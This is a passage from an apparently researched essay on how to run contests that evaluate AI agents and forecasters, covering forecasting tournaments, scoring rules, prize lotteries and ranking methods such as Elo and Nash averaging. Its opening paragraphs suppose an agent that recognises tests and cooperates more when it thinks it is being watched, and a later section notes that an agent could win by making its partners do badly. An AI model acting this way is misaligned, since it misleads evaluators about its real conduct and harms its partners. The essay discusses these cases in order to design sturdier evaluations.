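With *q* = 0.6, B scores 74% and beats A, although in real use it would cooperate only half the time. B wins whenever it recognises more than half the scenarios. Writing new scenarios doesn't help if they still look like tests, with tidy payoffs, numbered rounds and a partner whose only purpose is to tempt the agent.

Recognizing a test could also lower a model's score. A model that sees a negotiation as a textbook game might defect in the last round because that is the textbook strategy, even if it would treat a real customer fairly.

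Organizers could run each scenario in two versions with the same payoffs, one presented as a game and the other as ordinary work. If one agent's cooperation changes far more between versions than the others' does, its score probably depends on recognizing tests. Organizers could also read the agents' reasoning for remarks like GPT-5.2's, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

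### Secrecy or outside checking?

Other researchers need the scenarios to reproduce a result, but the scenarios are no longer secret once the organizers publish them. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the test.

SWE-bench Verified had many mistakes, even though three experts had reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests rejected correct fixes unless they used a function name that the task description never mentioned. If those 82 tasks are practically impossible without inside knowledge, a program that lacks it can score at most about 84% on the full set of 500. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

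Such mistakes would be harder to notice in a secret test of cooperation, where there is no agreed right answer. A scenario might penalize an agent for refusing an unfair deal, and outsiders would see only a low score. They would need the partners' instructions and the recorded games to judge whether the organizers' idea of cooperation was reasonable.

Publishing the entrants' code only partly solves the problem. The ARC Prize requires winners to release theirs, so others can study the method and run it on public puzzles, but they can't check the private score. Letting entrants evaluate their own systems is also risky. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, while those tested on at least 100 averaged 38.8%. These were different systems, so the gap isn't due to inflated scores alone. But small samples by themselves make scores noisier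 without raising their average, so selective testing or reporting may well explain part of the gap.

The better compromise for a yearly contest is to keep the scenarios secret until the final is over, publish them with the recorded games, and write new ones for the next round. People can then check the results, as they can with the K Prize, which uses public issues. Concordia's scenarios are also public now. However, scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

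Organizers can recover some of that comparison by running old winners on the new test. A frozen program can't have learned from scenarios written after it was finished. ARC's organizers ran entries from 2020 and 2024 on ARC-AGI-2, but the scores were too low to be very informative. The method requires saved copies of both the program and its language model. If an agent depends on a commercial model that its owner later changes or withdraws, nobody can repeat the run.

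If new scenarios are too expensive to write every year, the organizers can give a few outside researchers confidential access to the old ones. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test files before entries open. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later receives the files can use it to confirm that the organizers didn't change them after seeing the entries.

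## Do the best forecasters stay the best?

Like the K Prize, a forecasting tournament tests entrants on events that haven't happened yet, so the organizers have no answers to keep secret. The questions also change each year, so a tournament that runs for several years shows whether the same entrants keep doing well.

Researchers sometimes test AI forecasters on past questions instead, because they can score the answers immediately. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can enter such a test in many ways. A language model may have learned the outcome in training, or a publisher may have updated an old news page. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a test built in 2026 contains only questions whose outcomes are known, and one is whether a certain bridge will collapse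 by 2040. The outcome can be known that early only if the bridge has already collapsed or can no longer collapse.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when entrants submit their forecasts. Entrants therefore wait weeks or months for their scores.

### The Brier score

Most of the tournaments in this section use the Brier score or a close variant. For each possible outcome, the organizer takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.5.

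Here are two forecasters and three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the minister resign? | Yes | 90% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.18 |
| Will the central bank raise rates? | No | 10% | 0.02 | 30% | 0.18 |
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire? | No | 80% | 1.28 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.44 | | 0.36 |

Ana's score on the last question is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Ben wins, although Ana was closer on two of the three questions. If the two sides had signed, Ana would have averaged 0.04 and Ben 0.23, so the ranking depends on one event that neither of them controlled.

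Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *r*, the expected score on a yes/no question is

2(*r* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The first part vanishes only when *r* equals *p*. The second depends on how uncertain the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it.

That second part can give good forecasters bad scores. One tournament question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in the past, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Untrained people working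 alone did better, averaging 1.31.

### The Good Judgment Project

That question came from a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams competed, and each chose its own way of recruiting people and combining their forecasts. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions on the kinds of political and economic questions that the agencies put to their own analysts, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). The Good Judgment Project, a team launched by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin in all four years, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

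The project also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which had 85 and 114 scored questions. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 people to 12 conditions. Four conditions included about 45 minutes of training in probability, in which people learned to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Another four included training in imagining scenarios, and the last four had no training. Within each group of four, people either forecast alone, forecast alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, joined online teams of up to 25, or traded in a prediction market.

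At the end of the first year, the researchers took the five best people from each condition, called these 60 people superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. The researchers describe this group as the top 2%. They repeated the selection at the end of each later year.

The second-year Brier scores below cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. The columns show when people made their forecasts.

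| Group, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training lowered it by 18%, and the two together lowered it by 28%. Because people were assigned at random, training and teamwork probably caused most of these improvements. The true effect of training is probably larger, because some people in the second year's untrained groups had received scenario training the year before. Still, trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the first and last weeks.

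The project then combined everyone's forecasts into one. Its most successful formula averaged their log odds and multiplied the result by a factor estimated from past data. A factor of 2, for example, squares the odds, turning 7 to 3 (70%) into 49 to 9 (84%). Pushing the average towards certainty makes sense when each person holds different evidence, because the group then knows more than its typical member. The formula also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records or high effort.

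In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report a gain of up to 60% from this formula over a simple average of forecasts from a control condition. Some of that gain may come from the forecasters rather than the formula, since people in the control condition did not have the project's training or teams.

### Better forecasters or better teammates?

Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that the 60 superforecasters regressed to the mean in their second year, though some regression would be expected because some of them must have been lucky in the first. The group's later paper, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), reports that superforecasters did not show the expected regression two years in a row.

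Individual accuracy was less stable than that suggests. According to *Book Review* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Tetlock's book gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and says that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept their status. At that correlation, the superforecasters should have lost about a third of their lead in the second year. If the group's lead didn't shrink, something other than first-year skill must have made up the difference.

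The elite teams are the obvious candidate. The researchers took five people from each of 12 conditions, only three of which used teams, so 45 of the 60 had not worked in a team before. In the second year, all 60 worked in teams. Ordinary teamwork lowered scores by 18% among untrained people, and these teammates were exceptionally able.

Superforecasters also worked harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions against 61. The score averages over every day that a question is open, which favors people who keep updating. But updating can't fully explain their lead, since they were already well ahead in the first week, scoring 0.25 against 0.40 for trained ordinary teams (lower is better).

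The experiment can't show how much of the superforecasters' success came from skill and how much from their surroundings, because the project put all of them on elite teams. It could have separated the two effects by choosing 120 top performers, moving a random half to elite teams and leaving the rest where they were. The 2015 paper lists ability, practice, motivation and a better environment as explanations that reinforce one another, and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

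Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collect figures on how far accuracy persisted among the project's forecasters generally:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Brier-score ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
| Brier-score ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Prediction-market earnings ranks, seasons 2 and 3 | 0.25 |
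| Prediction-market earnings ranks, seasons 3 and 4 | 0.18 |

The gap between the first row and the next two is informative. Each half contained about 21 questions per person. A standard formula from psychological testing predicts how the correlation *r* grows when each half becomes *k* times as long:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Doubling the halves to about 43 questions gives a correlation of 0.86. So if luck with particular questions were the only difference between seasons, ranks should correlate at around 0.86, about twice the observed figure. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and ranks don't behave exactly like scores. But it suggests that much of the change in ranks came from things that change over a year, such as people's effort, their teams and the subjects in the news. Splitting a season into random halves hides those changes. For example, if a season has six questions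 about one war, a person who understands that war will do well in both halves.

The market ranks were less stable still. A trader's earnings depend on the prices that other people offer as well as on being right.

### Forecasting methods across the M-competitions

The M-competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis, compare statistical methods instead of people. Entrants receive many series of past figures, such as monthly sales, and predict the next values, which the organizers hold back. According to the magazine Chartered Banker (2019), the first competition used 1,001 series and the third, held in 2000, used 3,003. The first lesson the magazine lists from the two is that sophisticated methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count most, was one of the simple methods that proved hard to beat.

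The ranking of forecasting methods also depends on the error measure. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 loaves and 10 cakes. Method A predicts 980 loaves and 15 cakes, and method B predicts 900 loaves and 11 cakes. Method A has the smaller total error, at 25 items against 101, but method B has the smaller average percentage error, at 10% against 26%.

| Method | Average error in items | Average error in per cent |
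|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 26% |
| B | 50.5 | 10% |

A wins if the organizer counts items, because loaves dominate the total, but B wins on percentages, which treat both products equally. Both measures are reasonable. A baker worried about wasted flour would choose A, while a manager who wants every product in stock would choose B.

The organizers knew about this problem from the start. Makridakis' *Accuracy of Extrapolation Methods*, the paper on the first competition, reports several measures and examines what would have happened with a different selection of series. But percentage errors become infinite when the true value is zero, and average ranks depend on how many methods take part and don't show the size of the errors. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* leaves out average ranks for those last two reasons. It recommends dividing each method's error by the error of a naive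 forecast that repeats the last known value, so that every method is compared with the same simple baseline.

Simple methods did not keep their advantage. The winner of the fourth competition, in 2018, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, while entries that relied on machine learning alone mostly did badly. Two years later, machine-learning methods based on decision trees took the top places in the fifth competition.

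Some of this was surely progress in machine learning, but the test also changed. Business forecasters had questioned whether the fourth competition's data resembled theirs, and the fifth used retail sales. *M5 accuracy competition* (Spiliotis, 2020) describes these as grouped and correlated series, many of them intermittent, meaning that an item often sells nothing for days. A method that learns from many series at once can learn more from thousands of related products than from a collection of unrelated series. Separating the two explanations would require running the new methods on the old kind of data and the old methods on the new kind.

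### Superforecasters on unfamiliar ground

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for about three months on average and mostly concerned politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, gave superforecasters quite different questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes that might kill much or all of humanity, along with nearer events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages and rewarded people both for their own accuracy and for writing arguments that improved others' forecasts.

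By the middle of 2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters' strong record in geopolitics therefore gave them no overall advantage over the experts. They still showed skill, since they were generalists matching specialists in several fields.

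They did do worse on AI. Three questions asked how well AI models would score on established tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Progress was much faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that models in fact achieved:

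| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these forecasts were scored as yes/no questions, superforecasters would average a Brier score of about 1.55 and experts about 1.00. Someone who answered 50% each time would have done better, scoring 0.5. But there are only three questions, and they are closely related. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to miss all three, so this is closer to one large error than to three separate ones.

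The error fits a habit that normally helps forecasters. Good Judgment trained people to start from how often similar events had happened before, which works when next year resembles the last ten but not when the rate of change jumps.

Nobody has yet scored a long-range forecast from this tournament, and comparing the two groups' short-range accuracy didn't help to settle the long-range questions. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, but the groups tied on the questions that could be scored. Even a clear win for one side would have been indirect evidence, because predicting a test score two years ahead and predicting a catastrophe 78 years ahead may require different abilities.

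### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on hundreds of new questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites. Software generates the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices. On yes/no questions, ForecastBench counts the squared error once instead of for both outcomes, so a forecast's Brier score is half what it would be under the scoring used above.

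AI systems have quickly caught up with the human scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that the two would be equal in late 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

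*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasters stopped competing in 2024. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. The superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and the institute compares their scores with the AI systems' scores on later questions by adjusting statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

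Another difficulty is that entrants can see the market price for every market question. Dominus (2026) reanalysed 423,396 forecasts in the forum post *The Copier Line* and calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than they would have done by submitting the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median appeared to beat the price convincingly, and neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for having tested 527 entries.

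Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for those two, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were in the study from the start as the human standard, but it is weaker for Cassi, which people singled out because it had scored highest on many of the same questions.

Dominus also noticed that the superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index adds each entrant's advantage over the market to the market's average error on all questions so far, and the newer questions were harder. Everyone's points fell together, so the drop didn't affect the ranking. But anyone who compared an AI system's August points with the humans' April points would have underestimated the AI system.

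Rankings based on a few weeks of results are unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. By April, three of them had fallen below as more questions were resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). ForecastBench keeps new systems off its main leaderboard for 50 days for this reason. Dominus quotes the institute's finding that after that period, market rankings reach a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 and roughly 70% of the top quarter stay there. These figures suggest that luck with questions matters less by then, but they are little help in predicting how a system will rank after its rivals have had a year to improve.

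### AI forecasters in the Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest in which developers' bots and ten experienced human forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions in the same months. The organizers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. They choose the ten best bots using questions that the Pros don't answer, then combine those ten into a team and compare it with the Pros on the shared questions. This way, a bot's luck on the selection questions doesn't count in the comparison.

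Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's score against the Pros over six seasons. Zero would mean equal accuracy.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have nearly caught up with the Pros. The summer difference is far too small to count as a win for the Pros, although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such agents.

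The table also shows that short trends can mislead. After the second season, Metaculus reported that the bots' score had improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. The gap then widened for two seasons before nearly closing.

Individual bots kept their places fairly well. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* names the five prize winners from the end of 2024, and Metaculus published the top ten for spring 2026:

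| Bot | Fourth quarter 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| pgodzinai | 1 | 7 |
| MWG | 2 | not in the top ten |
| GreeneiBot2 | 3 | 1 |
| manticAI | 4 | 4 |
| histerio | 5 | not in the top ten |

Three of the earlier five finished in the top seven of the spring contest, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance in a field of 173 bots. The exact order means less, because the winner averaged 18.9 points and the runner-up 18.3, each with a margin of error of about four points.

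The developers' skill probably persisted, rather than any particular program. GreeneiBot2 used GPT-5 for some of its research in 2026, a model that didn't exist in 2024. Metaculus's own bots use nearly the same simple prompt every season, with whatever models are current. The best of them came fourth, sixth, first and second in the first four seasons, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, because other developers had built better systems around the same models.

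AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. His first example is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A negotiating agent constantly needs such forecasts, because it must judge how its partner will respond if it makes a concession or refuses to.

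### What cooperation contests can borrow

The forecasting results give a rough idea of how many scenarios a cooperation contest needs. If scenarios separated agents about as well as the Good Judgment Project's questions separated people, the formula for longer tests would give a reliability of about 0.58 with ten scenarios, 0.81 with 30 and 0.93 with 100. These estimates assume that the scenarios are independent, and ten versions of the same bargaining game would not be, just as the six questions about one war were not.

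Even 100 scenarios would not show whether a ranking will last until next year. The season-to-season correlations were much lower than the split-half figure, so organizers should repeat the contest before calling an agent a good cooperator in general. If they rerun the old winner on the new scenarios, they should also include its developer's latest version, because the comparison with Metaculus's own bots suggests the two may rank very differently.

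The superforecaster teams are directly relevant to contests that end with a final among the best agents. Agents that play only other finalists have better partners than before, so their scores may rise even if the agents haven't improved. An organizer can measure this effect by randomly assigning some finalists to also play with average entrants.

A forecast rarely changes the event it predicts, so thousands of people can answer the same question and face the same outcome. Researchers can then correct for hard questions by comparing each person with everyone else who answered. In a cooperation contest, two agents given the same negotiation scenario face the same test only until their first move. If one opens with a threat and its partner turns hostile, the rest of the scenario is harder for that agent than for a polite one. The organizer can't treat the extra difficulty as bad luck, because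 the agent caused it.

For the same reason, adding many bad forecasters doesn't change anyone else's Brier score, whereas adding a few programs was enough to change the winner of a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Researchers can also rescore old forecasts years later under any rule, as Mellers and colleagues did with two alternatives to the Brier score. They can rescore recorded negotiations too, but they can't tell from the recordings how an agent would have behaved with a different partner.

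## How do scoring rules and prizes change what entrants do?

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but few contests pay people according to their scores. Most give a prize or a title to the top scorer, and the forecast with the best expected score may be unlikely to win.

### Why honest reports score best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The Brier score meets this condition, because any gap between report and belief adds to the expected penalty. With the squared error counted once, as on ForecastBench, the algebra for a belief *p* and a report *r* is

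*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who thought an event was 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% and only 0.40 for forecasting 100%.

Proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 70% and two forecasters who report 90% and 51%. The second forecaster has the better expected Brier score, but the first has the better expected spherical score, which is also a proper rule.

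### A single prize rewards standing apart

Suppose three people forecast an event with a true chance of 60%, and they report 0%, 60% and 100%. The person who said 100% wins if the event happens, and the person who said 0% wins if it doesn't. The honest forecaster, who said 60%, has the best expected score but never finishes first. If they reported 100% instead, they would tie for first 60% of the time and, if a coin toss breaks the tie, win the prize 30% of the time.

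Asking more questions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose there are 20 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 60%, and 1,000 people report 60% on all of them. They tie, so each has a 0.1% chance of the prize. A newcomer who reports 61% on every question has a slightly worse expected score than theirs, but beats them all if at least 13 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 42%. Real forecasters never agree this closely, so an entrant has to move further from their true belief to separate their score from the others, which lowers their expected score more.

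Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without using chance can make honest reports do better than every dishonest one. With finitely many possible outcomes and finitely many forecasters, a forecaster's reports can affect who wins in only finitely many ways. But a forecaster can report infinitely many different probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as honest ones.

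The best evidence that real entrants think this way comes from a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the prize-winning top five. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the tactic is or how much it reduces accuracy.

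Exaggeration may help an organizer who only wants the crowd's average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under one common model, a simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. The Good Judgment Project got a similar benefit by moving its average closer to 0% or 100% afterwards. An organizer who can do that is better off with honest forecasts, because they then control the size of the adjustment.

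The same incentive affects contests between agents. Suppose one negotiating agent scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 2, another scores 48 with a standard deviation of 10, and winning will take about 60 points. The first agent is better but has almost no chance of winning, while the second has about a 12% chance. An entrant who cares only about winning should submit the second.

### Drawing lots for the prize

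Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty by making the prize a lottery. They turn each person's penalty into a score *R* between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 1. With *n* forecasters and one question, each person's chance of winning is

(1/*n*) × (1 + own *R* − average *R* of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the other people's scores, so their own chance of winning rises and falls with their own proper score, and an honest report maximizes it. In the example with three forecasters, the chances are:

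| Forecast | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 0% | 42% |
| 100% | 60% | 34% |

If the honest forecaster switched to 100%, their chance in the lottery would fall from 42% to about 37%.

The drawback is that winning depends heavily on luck. With *n* entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so in a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster would lose at least 98% of the time. Averaging the chances over many questions before drawing a winner doesn't raise that limit.

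A second version does better by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, and forecasters believe they are, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, and the most accurate one becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, though this may take many questions. Suppose two forecasters have average scores of 0.85 and 0.80. The better one wins each lottery with a probability of 52.5%, and so wins the prize about 69% of the time after 100 questions and 94% after 1,000. Giving the prize to the higher total score would pick the better forecaster about 99% of the time after only 100 questions, if both had been honest and the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 per question.

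Contests with more entrants need far more questions. If one of 100 forecasters scores 0.05 above the rest, it takes about 40,000 questions for that person's expected lead in lottery wins to equal one standard deviation of luck. Organizers of a large contest would probably lose less accuracy by tolerating some exaggeration than by using a lottery.

The lottery also fails when entrants play one another. The proof that it works requires that nobody can influence a rival's score, but in cross-play an agent can raise its chance of winning the prize by making its partners do badly.

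### What a duplicate does to a ranking

The method for combining results affects who wins even when every entrant plays honestly. Suppose four people enter a rock-paper-scissors contest with programs that each repeat a single move, and two of the programs always play rock.

| Entry | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock (each copy) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 2 |

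Paper comes first only because it had two rocks to beat. Unlike what the sacrificial teams did in 2004, this can happen without cheating, because entrants who start from the same template or language model may produce near-copies by accident.

**Elo.** The Elo system, which Concordia's organizers used, predicts that entrant *i* beats entrant *j* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)),

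where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are their ratings. After a match, *i*'s rating changes by *K* × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. With *K* = 32, the favourite gains about 11.5 points for winning and drops 20.5 for losing.

After a complete round robin, fully fitted Elo ratings rank entrants in the same order as their total results, so paper still comes first in the example. A single number per entrant also can't represent a cycle. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three moves the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose outcome is certain.

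This also happens with serious programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) looked at three Go programs: two versions of AlphaGo, and Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings. Giving each program a few extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle corrected the predictions, but entering copies of a program can still distort these extended ratings.

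Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a different method, **Nash averaging**, that ignores copies of entrants. It is based on a game in which two players each choose an entrant, or a random mixture of entrants, to compete for them. The method finds a mixture that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly across entrants. Each entrant's rating is its average result against that mixture, with results expressed as log odds of winning.

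In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture gives each move a weight of one third. If someone enters a second copy of rock, the two copies get one sixth each, so the total weight on rock is unchanged and all four entries still tie.

In return, the organizer loses control over which opponents count. If one entrant is favoured against every other, it gets all the weight, and the method ranks the rest only by how they do against it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object that the method may also judge agents on a handful of tasks and discard the others, and that its results can be very sensitive to which agents take part. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and similar tasks, the human player tied with the best programs because the method gave weight to the games that were hard for programs.

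### Letting the scenarios vote

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, which avoids adding up scores on different scales. In the Atari example in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), each game counts as one vote, which ranks the agents by average score.

Suppose three agents finish in the order A-B-C in four scenarios, B-C-A in three, and C-A-B in two. If each scenario counts as one vote, A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

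- Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats. Each beats one, so all three tie.
- Ranked pairs accepts the results in order of their margins and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C.
- Maximal lotteries looks for a set of probabilities that no other set can beat on average. Here it gives A 56%, C 33% and B 11%.

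Lanctot and colleagues compare the methods on three properties:

| Property | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that beats every rival head to head wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding near-copies doesn't change the result | No | Yes | Yes |
| If two sets of scenarios agree on a winner, the combined set does too | No | No | Yes |

No voting method can have both the first and third properties without using chance. Maximal lotteries has all three properties because it can assign probabilities to agents instead of choosing a single winner, which is awkward if the contest has one prize. An organizer can get a ranking by removing the agents with positive probability and repeating the calculation, but in this example that would remove all three agents at once.

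All three methods ignore the size of a win within a scenario. An agent that does slightly better than its rival in five scenarios and disastrously worse in four still wins 5 to 4. This discards important information in a cooperation contest, where a failed negotiation may be much worse than a slightly unfair deal.

### Testing against every simple strategy

Changing how scores are calculated doesn't add any opponents. In *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) tried to avoid hand-picking opponents by testing strategies against complete classes. A complete class contains every deterministic strategy that bases its move on its own last *X* moves and the opponent's last *Y* moves.

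A strategy in the class specifies an opening, whose length in moves is the larger of *X* and *Y*, and a reply to each of the 2^(*X*+*Y*) possible recent histories. If *X* and *Y* are both 1, there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies. If strategies remember one of their own moves and two of the opponent's, there are 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024.

In the class of 32 strategies, the one that always defects won the round robin, because many of the others don't respond to exploitation. It then fell behind in an evolutionary contest like Axelrod's simulated generations, because the strategies it exploited easily soon disappeared. Even with a complete class, then, which strategy is best depends on how much weight the organizer gives the weak ones.

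Mathieu and Delahaye next added other strategies to the class of 1,024, one at a time, and reran the evolutionary contest. Tit for Tat came 13th. First place went to a harsher variant that plays Tit for Tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then defects forever. It also finished among the top three in a field of 5,021 strategies, most of them drawn at random from classes with longer memories.

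Not every class winner did as well in other contests. One won a contest between 2,048 strategies from two complete classes, but came 16th in a more varied field of 66.

The method has its own biases. The class of 32 includes four copies of the strategy that always defects, because four different tables of replies produce the same behaviour. Mathieu and Delahaye left such duplicates in, reporting that they made very little difference. Their matches also had no errors. Errors would probably badly hurt a strategy that never forgives two defections in a row, since a few flipped moves could end cooperation for the rest of the match.

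Nobody can list every simple agent that negotiates in text, but an organizer could list every combination of settings for a few traits, such as the opening demand, the speed of concessions, the response to a threat and the willingness to walk away. Three settings for each of these four traits would give 81 possible partners. The organizer would still choose the traits, but would have to include combinations that don't fit their own idea of a typical partner.

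### Changing the conditions for the finalists

The social learning strategies tournament, which Luke Rendell and colleagues described in *Science* in 2010, varied the game as well as the opponents. Entrants wrote rules for simulated individuals. In each round, an individual could try out a new behaviour, copy someone else's or use one it already knew. Individuals earned points only by using a behaviour they already knew, and the value of each behaviour could change without warning as the environment changed.

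The tournament drew 104 entries. The organizers first ran contests between pairs of strategies, then had the ten best compete all at once. In the final they varied the conditions, including how fast the environment changed and how often copying went wrong. The winner, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying.

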